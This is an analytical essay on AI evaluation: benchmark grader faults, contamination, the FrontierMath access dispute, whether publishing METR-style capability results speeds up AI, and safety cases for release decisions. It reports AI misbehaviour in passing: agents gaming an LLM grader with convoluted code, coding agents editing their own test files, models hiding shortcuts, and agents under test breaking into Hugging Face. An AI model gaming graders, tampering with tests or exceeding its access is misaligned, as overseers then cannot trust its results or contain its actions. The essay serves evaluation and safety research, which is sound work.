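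*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that penalising suspicious outputs can teach a model to disguise its shortcuts. It proposes instead leaving the reward for a suspicious attempt unchanged and fixing the grader while training continues, so that the model has no reason to hide the shortcut. Automated checks must first confirm that the new grader blocks the shortcut and still accepts valid solutions. These checks are needed because many repairs are faulty. In Rajan's audit, a language model wrote new tests, and 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix.

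Grader research probably has large effects on both safety and capabilities, but developers already have strong reasons to pay for it. If they would have fixed most grader faults anyway, a safety funder adds less to both safety and capabilities than the importance of graders suggests. The funder's money probably does more for safety when it goes to faults that customers are slow to notice. For example, one wrong fix in Rajan's audit removed security checks from a login system and still passed its tests.

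Training can also reveal faults in a test. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an attempt to use its grader as a training reward. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the language model that did part of the grading to accept bad answers. The problem stopped after the researchers added a check on the style of answers. An ordinary test run might never have exposed this fault, because nothing in it pushes the model to search for weaknesses in the grader.

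### Practice questions can replace the test

Many benchmarks come with a separate set of practice questions for training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, which appeared in the proceedings of the ACL language-technology conference in July 2026, compared training on those with training on the test itself. They used reinforcement learning on small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. The results for the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, are percentages of test questions answered correctly:

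| Test | Before training | After training on practice questions | After training on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler (harder mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA (health-care exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Seeing the test questions in advance raised the score by less than half a point. On HeadQA, a tenth of the practice questions produced about 90% of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers, gave the more familiar result that training on the test questions leads to a much higher score than training on practice questions. On MATH, the same model scored 42.0% after fine-tuning on practice questions with worked reasoning and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test questions, both below its score before fine-tuning.

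Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer show whether a model generalises. A more favourable reading is that the models learned everything the test covers from the practice questions. In reinforcement learning, a model gets feedback only on whether its answer was right, so memorising answers is harder than when it is trained to copy them.

Hiding the test questions doesn't stop a developer from using a benchmark as a target, because the developer only needs similar questions, which companies now sell. The evidence comes from small models and mostly mathematical tests, though the gap between training on similar questions and training on the test questions themselves was also small with another model family and with questions on medicine and logic. The gap could be larger for long agent tasks, where two tasks of the same kind may have little in common.

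Chen and colleagues also trained each model on questions of a single difficulty level. Models trained on the hardest questions did well on easy ones, while models trained on easy questions struggled with hard ones. If this holds more widely, the difficult tasks most useful for evaluating advanced models are also the best to train on, once a model can sometimes solve them.

### Benchmarks where a high score is progress

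On some benchmarks, a record score is a technical advance. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, call these progress-oriented benchmarks and argue that the field should have more. Their example is the NanoGPT speed run, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The record fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to just under three minutes about a year later. The contest produced new training methods, including the optimiser Muon, and Jin and colleagues say such discoveries often work for language models in general.

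Researchers turned the contest into an environment for AI agents. The software inserts its own data and measure of error, so an agent can't win by making the task easier. OpenAI's o3 model wrote and revised about 900 programs, the best of which cut the training time from 175.2 seconds to 172.7. That program's main change was to store some large tables of numbers at lower precision. The 1.4% improvement was similar to the gains between human records at that stage.

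Most benchmarks advance capabilities indirectly, as a side effect, whereas this one exists to produce better training methods. Officials can learn something from it about whether AI can improve AI. But they could learn much of the same from a test in which agents reproduce old records, and Jin and colleagues mention one built on the same speed run. Such a test doesn't reward new discoveries, although a model might score well only because it has read about the old ones.

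### Who had access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep. Many people had assumed that no AI company could see the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

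Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. It asked before the November announcement and received permission before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

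In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on a forum that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing problems by email to prevent leaks. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the funding. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept it.

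Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had not answered a question about whether it used the problems in training o3. The headline quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus on how OpenAI presented the model. Epoch could not yet confirm OpenAI's score independently because it was still finishing the held-out set, but its lead mathematician said he personally believed the score.

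Some critics worried less about training than about repeated testing, which the verbal promise, as Besiroglu described it, did not rule out. A company that has the answers can test every small experimental model, while one that must ask Epoch for a score learns only how its finished model did. These critics thought that contributors who wanted to create a warning sign had given OpenAI a private target for improving its models. One defender expected the public to gain more from knowing how fast AI was improving than it would lose from faster progress. Another questioned whether 300 problems mattered when developers already had a vast supply of hard ones.

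Market prices partly support that last point. One forum user put the cost of making the benchmark at roughly $400,000 to $2 million, about the same as one quarterly contract for RL environments. OpenAI could easily have paid for another set of problems, though few people can write them at research level. The direct effect on capabilities was therefore probably small. The harm to contributors is clearer, because some might have refused to take part if they had known.

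Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start. Its *Funders* page commits it to disclosing such agreements publicly, and says that it prefers projects with public results and considers whether it will have full editorial independence. These terms disclose what a sponsor can see, but they don't limit how the sponsor uses it. The page also lists two further FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026, a data audit and a verifier that grades solutions to a set of open problems. An AI that solves an open problem has advanced mathematics, so the verifier resembles the progress-oriented benchmarks.

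### From Epoch to Mechanize

Epoch's largest listed donor is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation's listed grants to Epoch total about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, government bodies and investment firms. It describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and says some of its projects may speed up AI development and others may slow it down.

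In 2025 Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, left with his colleagues Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil to start Mechanize. They planned to sell simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, with the aim of automating the whole economy. Nat Friedman is among the company's investors, according to *Software Engineer, Mechanize*, a job listing on Welcome to the Jungle. Friedman had also paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath.

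Critics said money meant for AI safety had helped develop people who were now speeding up AI. Epoch had raised funds and recruited on a forum where many readers worry about AI risk, so some readers had assumed it shared their concerns. A few critics asked whether Mechanize would pay for any use of Epoch's benchmarks. Defenders replied that the founders had publicly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for years, and that donors had received the research they paid for. One investor in Mechanize said the company had no trouble raising money, so his investment had only replaced someone else's.

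Whether or not the founders betrayed anyone, the market for environments would have grown without Mechanize, because many other companies were already selling them by early 2026. But interviewees told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck was making more tasks without losing quality, which suggests that people with the founders' skills are hard to replace.

In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* described talks between the two companies. Asianet Newsable's *Google Eyes $1.5B Investment In AI Coding Startup* added that Google wanted the staff to strengthen both model evaluation and model development. In September, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* reported that Google had completed the deal and that Besiroglu's online profile showed him at Google DeepMind since August. The reported price suggests that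 Google valued Mechanize's skills and technology highly, but it doesn't show how much of that skill came from Epoch or what the founders would have done without their years there.

### Keeping tests out of training

A held-out set is the most common protection. It works well against memorised answers, but less well against training on similar tasks, as Chen and colleagues found. It also makes results harder to reproduce, because only the people who hold the set can repeat the test. If the set is small, the scores are imprecise. For example, if a model solves 25% of 50 problems, the standard error is about 6 points, so its true rate could plausibly be between 13% and 37%. Running the test on a company's servers may also expose the questions, unless the company keeps no record of them.

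Some evaluators go further and publish scores without releasing any tasks. Outsiders then have to trust that the tasks are sound, and the history of SWE-bench gives them reason to be careful. Working alone, Rajan could audit SWE-bench Verified, with checks that cost $14.36 in AI model fees, because the tasks and correct fixes were public. Outsiders can't do this with a secret benchmark. If an AI company paid for the tasks and kept a copy, it may be one of the few parties able to find the errors, and it may have no reason to announce them. An evaluator can reduce the problem by letting a few independent reviewers see everything, but each additional reviewer makes a leak more likely.

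Contracts can restrict what a company does with test tasks it has seen. A useful contract would be in writing, cover testing of unfinished models as well as training, and let the evaluator disclose the deal and publish bad results. These terms need not reduce reproducibility, since the company and the evaluator can both run the test. Such contracts are hard to enforce because outsiders can't see a company's training data and staff may include test material by accident. A written promise at least creates a legal risk if a whistleblower reveals a breach. A rule that the evaluator keeps the tasks to itself and tests only finished models is easier to enforce, but then the company can't check a score it disputes.

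Another proposal is to have no fixed test. Auditors would examine each model however they thought best and give an overall judgement, so developers would have no stable set of tasks to train on. But a second team could not repeat the audit exactly, and this year's verdict would be hard to compare with last year's. The result would also depend on the auditors' skill and independence, and auditors who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. If they published their methods and full records afterwards, others could check their reasoning, but developers could then train later models on those records.

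## What published capability results do to investment and preparedness

A developer needs a test's tasks, or something very like them, to train a model on it, but anyone can read a published score. When METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take a human programmer about 12 hours, investors, rival companies, officials and newspaper readers all got the same number. That estimate might lead investors to put more money into AI and officials to start work on safety rules sooner. Whether publishing it lowers risk depends on who learns most from it and who then acts differently.

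### Christiano's argument for publishing

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that sharing information about what AI systems can and can't do greatly reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He meant test tasks and results, descriptions of where models fail, and small design improvements that testers can't easily separate from their results. He had helped start the evaluations team that later became METR, but he was speaking only for himself.

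He first argued that the people who set the pace of AI development learn little from published capability results, because they work with language models every day and already have a good sense of what the models can do. Officials and scientists in other fields lack that sense, so in his view they learn much more.

He also expected clear information to affect policy more than it affected investment. Many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could and running short of chips, money and trained researchers, so a few more enthusiasts would add less than the first ones had. Governments seemed to care more about whether experts agreed on what the systems could do. Companies needed the information too, because they decide how well to guard a model partly by estimating what a thief could do with it, and will guard it badly if that estimate is too low.

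Christiano thought that progress in language models had come mainly from scale (larger models and more computing power) and from general gains in efficiency. It had depended little on researchers knowing in detail what models could do. A published result would therefore speed up progress mostly by attracting money, and much less by improving research.

He estimated that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, but called the figure a wild guess. He also thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. If they cut it by 20%, his ratio implies that acceleration adds back 2 to 4 points. Nobody has measured either number. Publishing would do net harm only if his ratio were too high by a factor of more than five, but that margin is less reassuring because the ratio is a guess.

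Christiano applied the argument to language-model agents. The agents of 2023 wrote out their plans in ordinary language and took one step at a time, so people could read what they were doing. He thought this was an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, so he worried less about results that might speed it up. But he was unsure whether faster progress on agents was good overall, and he would have strongly discouraged anyone from pursuing it as a safety project. A reader pointed out that the case for publishing could hold even for someone who didn't favor agents, and he agreed.

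### A day now for half a day later

Christiano had another reason to think that acceleration does less harm than it seems to. Suppose companies spend billions of dollars on larger models but only millions on turning them into useful agents. Cheap improvements to agents would then go unmade, creating what people in this debate call an overhang. Once agents became valuable enough, investment would rise quickly and abilities would jump. Spending on agents earlier would use up some of the cheap improvements while models are still weak, so progress would be slower later, when it is more dangerous.

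He guessed that one day of speed-up now, achieved by improving agents, would return half a day later. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much for technical safety work as a day now, because more people will be working on the risks and they can study systems closer to the ones they fear. Let *r* be the fraction of a day that comes back and *v* the value of a later day compared with a present one. Then

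value of the trade, in present days = *r* × *v* − 1

His two guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. He was open to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, and thought *v* could be much more than 2 in many cases.

| Fraction of the day returned (*r*) | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth three times as much (*v* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
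| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

Giving up a day now breaks even if 1/*v* of a day is regained later, where *v* is the value of a later day relative to a present one. Someone who thinks later days are worth three times as much needs to regain only a third of a day. Regaining 0.9 of a day is enough if later days are worth at least about 11% more than present ones, but regaining nothing is a loss however valuable later days are.

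The effect also depends on what investors fund. Averaged over every kind of AI progress, *r* must be zero, because speeding everything up by a day brings each later stage a day closer. Christiano expected *r* to be positive for neglected fields and negative for well-funded ones, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware. A negative *r* means that speeding up now makes later progress faster too. At *r* = −0.2 and *v* = 2, the trade loses 1.4 days. By his reasoning, a test result that leads investors to fund better agents could be harmless, while one that leads them to fund better chips would do damage. Even in 2023, he thought that acceleration in general was harmful on balance, though much less so than many of his readers feared.

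### The demand for stronger proof

Other alignment researchers answered this kind of reasoning in the same year. They held that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI should treat faster public progress as bad unless the evidence otherwise is overwhelming. They wanted more than a plausible argument because capabilities work brings money and prestige, which makes people quick to find reasons for it. Any group can also act without asking the others, and if every safety researcher reasons that somebody else would soon have done the same work, the small accelerations add up.

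Christiano roughly estimated that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and none of them cared about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Another safety researcher disputed the claim about incentives and said that discomfort and social pressure push most alignment researchers away from capabilities work.

The critics also argued that small gains compound, so that a little progress now becomes a lot of progress later. Whether this is right depends on how abilities grow. If they double every four months, a sudden 1% gain brings every later milestone forward by a little under two days, whether the gain comes three years before the dangerous point or one, so compounding doesn't make earlier gains matter more. But suppose more capable AI also speeds up AI research, so that abilities grow at a rate proportional to their square. A 1% gain then removes about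 1% of the remaining time, which is 11 days if three years remain and fewer than 4 if one does. In that case the critics are right that earlier gains bring the dangerous point forward by more.

Both sides cited the history of chain-of-thought prompting, which greatly improves results by getting a model to reason in writing before it answers. The critics said that a small circle of hobbyists knew about it for years, and that companies began to train models for it only after it became widely known, so the lack of publicity had slowed progress. Christiano said that several people found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it failed to spread because few people had access to the model and the technique didn't yet work very well. If he is right, publicity a year earlier would have changed little, but the timing fits both accounts.

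The demand for stronger proof applies most clearly to work that directly makes AI more capable. A published score does this only through the people who react to it, while a description of the agent software behind the score is closer to capabilities research. METR's predecessor made a similar distinction in August 2023, when it published how many of its agents had completed each task but left out the transcripts and the details of how it had built the agents. One reader, worried that companies would compete for the best result, suggested publishing only the highest score on each task. The team replied that its format also made models harder to compare.

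### What the time horizon measures

METR later published scores for named models, and these became its best-known work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method. People with suitable expertise did a set of software and reasoning tasks while METR recorded how long they took. AI agents then tried the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to their successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

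probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, it succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for 12 hours or that it can reliably finish a 12-hour task.

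Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of roughly 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's first reasoning model o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee thinks the last figure did a lot to create an impression that progress was accelerating. But its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks and too few were left to determine the limit of its abilities.

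METR plots AI time horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, which makes each doubling look equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming this. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold rise between GPT-4 and o1 lies in the 2-to-30-minute range, so reading it as a tenfold rise in ability overstates the gain. The later rises don't have this problem.

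Another complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's data no model had scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work in some ways. It argues that a chart of those results would have had much less impact. That is probably true, so the strength of the reaction depended partly on which result METR chose to headline, not only on what the models could do.

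Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new METR results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR has added much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks that a program can check, some abilities kept improving exponentially.

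### Who reads the chart

METR says it publishes evidence about AI abilities, risks and safeguards "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and it wants the public, governments and companies to have early warnings. In 2024 Barnes told Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that METR's basic mission was to keep dangerous AI developments from taking the world by surprise. Neither description mentions investors. METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

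The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart obsessively and suggests, half in jest, that it is holding up the global stock market. It also says that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the line going up. This is good evidence that investors follow the chart but weak evidence that it affects spending, because the article doesn't name an investor who spent more because of it, and companies had other reasons to build data centres. If the chart did influence some of that spending, part of the money went into hardware, where Christiano's timing argument is least reassuring.

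The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores on the time-horizon chart, as the reader in 2023 had feared. But AI coding tools would sell without the chart, so it probably added little to the companies' incentive to improve at long software tasks.

Officials also receive the numbers. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced a 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. They told policymakers that the best systems could complete software tasks of about 40 minutes half the time in January 2025, and of over two hours by August. METR also advises the European AI Office under a paid contract and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, so its work reaches people who write rules. To show that the chart changed a rule or a budget, we would need evidence of a decision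 that somebody would have made differently without it, which a figure in a briefing doesn't provide.

Published capability results have most clearly changed what forecasters predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below roughly 15. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, although she didn't take the exact number literally. *METR Time Horizons*, by another forecaster, uses the faster recent trend, about tenfold a year, to support a median forecast of three years until artificial general intelligence. So far, the chart has demonstrably changed little beyond these forecasters' expectations, though they may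 influence policy later.

Companies that might buy AI seem harder to convince with capability results. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record METR score won't by itself persuade American firms to let AI work unsupervised.

Published results can also discourage investment. The Star describes METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers thought AI tools made them about 20% faster but were 19% slower with them. Sceptics used it as proof that AI coding was mostly hype, though METR later estimated that the tools had come to speed people up by about 20%. In 2026 METR began measuring AI research ability in dollars, using what The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains is an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human cost the same for the same improvement. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speed run, where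 it estimated that human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. That result would have given a research manager reason to hesitate before replacing staff with agents, and a horizon in dollars is easier to use in a budget than one in hours.

### When the chart and the workplace disagree

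If the chart overstates what AI can do at work, investors and officials are both reacting to an inflated number. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart does overstate it, using data that companies have released about their own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A model with a 12-hour horizon on the simplified curve would pass about 80% of three-hour tasks. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap between 46% and 80% is too large to ignore.

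The same figures also show success on the longer tasks nearly tripling in seven months. Naam's criticism therefore applies mostly to treating the horizon as a length of real working time, and to forecasts that extend it directly to jobs lasting months. Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted, so the chart's growth rate may not apply to the workplace either.

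An exaggerated chart at least encourages officials to prepare too early rather than too late, though a few false alarms would make the next warning easier to dismiss. It also encourages investors to spend too much. Publishing results from messier work next to the main chart corrects both errors, and METR's November update partly does this.

### Christiano's premises after three years

In 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks, an unusual test of Christiano's view that insiders already know what their models can do. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the main finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor.

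METR's own researchers had not expected this. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who works there, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic had already put it at 1.5 or more in a document published six weeks before. Outsiders, even experts, learned more than the company did, as Christiano would have predicted. But they were surprised partly because they had not believed what Anthropic had already said in public, and an independent evaluator can make such claims easier to believe even when it finds nothing new.

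Rival companies are also insiders, but they know their own models and not Anthropic's. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, says the company did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance. The site is a poor source, but Rodriguez also describes heavy redactions. If the explanation is sincere, Anthropic thought its competitors could learn something useful from a safety assessment. It probably held back evidence about training and research methods, while METR could publish its overall conclusions. That fits a narrower version of Christiano's premise, in which headline results mostly inform outsiders but the details behind them can help rivals.

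Christiano's claim that progress came mainly from scale has held up less well. Bengio and colleagues say that the large gains of 2025 came mostly without larger training runs, and that every major general-purpose model now goes through reinforcement learning (RL) to improve its reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where a program can check the answers. Companies that train models on tasks can use a detailed account of a model's failures to decide which tasks to make or to buy on the market for RL environments. Christiano's reason for expecting little help to researchers is therefore weaker than in 2023.

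Companies scale up task training by using more computing power for it, and *METR Time Horizons* expects the faster pace of progress to end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of that computing power. A published weakness is useful for training only if someone can grade the skill. Every developer can learn from METR's finding that models design poor evaluations, but the finding is hard to train on because nobody has an automatic grader for evaluation quality. Publishing results about judgement therefore probably helps developers improve their models less than publishing results about code.

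Training agents on tasks has also undermined the idea that they are unusually safe. In 2023 Christiano thought that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking. One of his readers objected that companies would train agents on whole tasks, which would give them less incentive to reason in steps that people can follow. Serious reward hacking has since appeared first, in coding agents that edit their own test files.

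Agents are no longer a neglected field either. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of them a day in October 2026. By Christiano's rule, the return on a day of speed-up falls towards zero or below as investment in a field grows. That moves agents to the top row of the table, where the whole day is lost. The present days are also more valuable now. If AI is already doubling the pace of research at a leading company, these are some of the later days that Christiano wanted to save. The timing argument was neutral in 2023 but now counts against speeding up agents, so the case for publishing has to rest on what people learn from the results.

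The hardest premise to test is that people prepare more because of what they learn. OpenAI reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. In July, as METR later reported, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Growth in safety and alignment time picked up significantly after OpenAI responded to the incident. Christiano had allowed for such an event in 2023, when he wrote that information about capabilities would drive policy unless a major warning event came first. The incident seems to have increased safety work at OpenAI more than any score did. But OpenAI's staff knew its models' scores whether or not they were published, so their response is little evidence of how governments respond.

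Some developers now publish capability measurements and want others to do the same. OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to report signs of recursive self-improvement. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has also released figures on how well its models predict text after their first stage of training, and has proposed that companies use such figures to agree on a pace of development. Rivals would learn from these figures how far ahead OpenAI is, and might hurry to catch up. But they would also need such figures to check that nobody was breaking an agreement to slow down.

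## How evaluations support decisions to release or restrict a model

Nobody has to act on a published score, so some AI companies have announced in advance which abilities would lead them to restrict a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a goal.

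Companies judge in steps whether a model could cause serious harm, because they can't let it attack real banks and power stations to find out. Evaluators pick a threat, choose a task that represents it, and get the model to do the task as well as it can. They then compare the model's score with a capability threshold, and the company takes a precaution if the score is above it. A mistake at any step can lead to the wrong decision.

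| Step | Validity question | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Have the evaluators thought of every serious way to cause harm? | Nobody tests for the danger that matters |
| Task | Would a model that fails this task also fail at the real attack? | The model fails the test but can still help an attacker by another route |
| Elicitation | Did the evaluators get the model's best work? | The score is too low |
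| Score | Were there enough attempts, and did the grader accept only real successes? | Chance or a faulty grader decides the result |
| Capability threshold | Does real danger begin at about this score? | The precaution comes too late, or restricts a harmless model |
| Precaution | Does it reduce the risk, and will the company really take it? | A correct warning changes nothing |

### A safety case based on inability

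A safety case turns these steps into a written argument that outsiders can check, and engineers keep it up to date for as long as the system exists. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for safety cases about AI systems that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

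Their template argues that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards. They chose this inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood. A developer could also argue from control (the safeguards would prevent harm) or from trustworthiness (the model could do harm but reliably won't). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument and warns that such a case might not be sound even for the next few models.

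The template starts with the claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. For familiar kinds of attack, the developer describes threats by attacker, method and target, and tests at least those that require the least skill. In the main example, the attacker has some technical knowledge but no security expertise, and wants to break into critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person's skill to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

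Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges are used to test for this threat, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The model has to retrieve a hidden string of text from a test system, which makes grading easy. The developer also needs to know how people score without AI. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the challenges with a search engine and 18% with the model, while apprentices solve 30%. The claim then appears to hold. But if the apprentices in the study were unusually good and typical ones solve only 15%, the model has crossed the threshold and nobody has noticed. Goemans and colleagues also point out that volunteers in a study may be less motivated than real attackers.

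Under the template, developers list the ways the argument could fail, which are called defeaters. For instance, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. But harm could occur before the company responds, and the company would have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. It also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

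The template also assumes that a model unable to help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This assumption is less certain for AI than for people, whose skills tend to build on each other. A model could be useless to a beginner who can't follow its instructions but still save an expert team months of work.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that probabilities might be more accurate. If a safety case needs six independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. So even when each claim is well supported, the case has about a one-in-four chance of failing. If it fails, the model might still be safe, but the developer would not have shown it.

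### The assumptions behind a test

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. They list three assumptions behind evaluations of existing models, and they think all three are easier to defend when the danger is human misuse than when it is an AI system acting on its own.

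| Assumption | When people misuse the model | When the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered all the relevant threats | Experts may be able to justify it, though less easily against states | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task | Possible with enough knowledge of the field | Unclear how, because the model may work in ways no human would |
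| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Possible if they have better access to the model than attackers do | Unclear how, because they need to find the model's true limit |

Companies also use tests to judge whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for precursors, milder abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this use of tests. Three repeat the assumptions above, applied to future threats and to precursors. The other four are that dangerous abilities can't arise without the precursors, that the gap between them is long enough to notice, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate.

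Testing for a precursor ability gives less warning when progress speeds up. Suppose a dangerous ability requires four times the time horizon of its precursor, and horizons double every four months. The dangerous ability then appears eight months after the precursor, and a company that tests every six months could have as little as two months' warning. If horizons double every two months, the dangerous ability appears after only four months, and the company could have no warning.

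Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. Since they believe nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, their rule would come close to a ban on more capable models. People who reject a ban could still support requiring developers to declare their assumptions, because a developer that must explain why its elicitation was good enough gives critics a specific claim to check. Barnett and Thiergart also want evaluations to continue when the assumptions are weak, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe.

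### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

Breaking into a well-defended test system shows that a model has the skill to do so. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because the model may have had a poor prompt or too few tools, or it may have held back. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show the least a model can do but not the most. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of a certain type in a security benchmark. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better agent software, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

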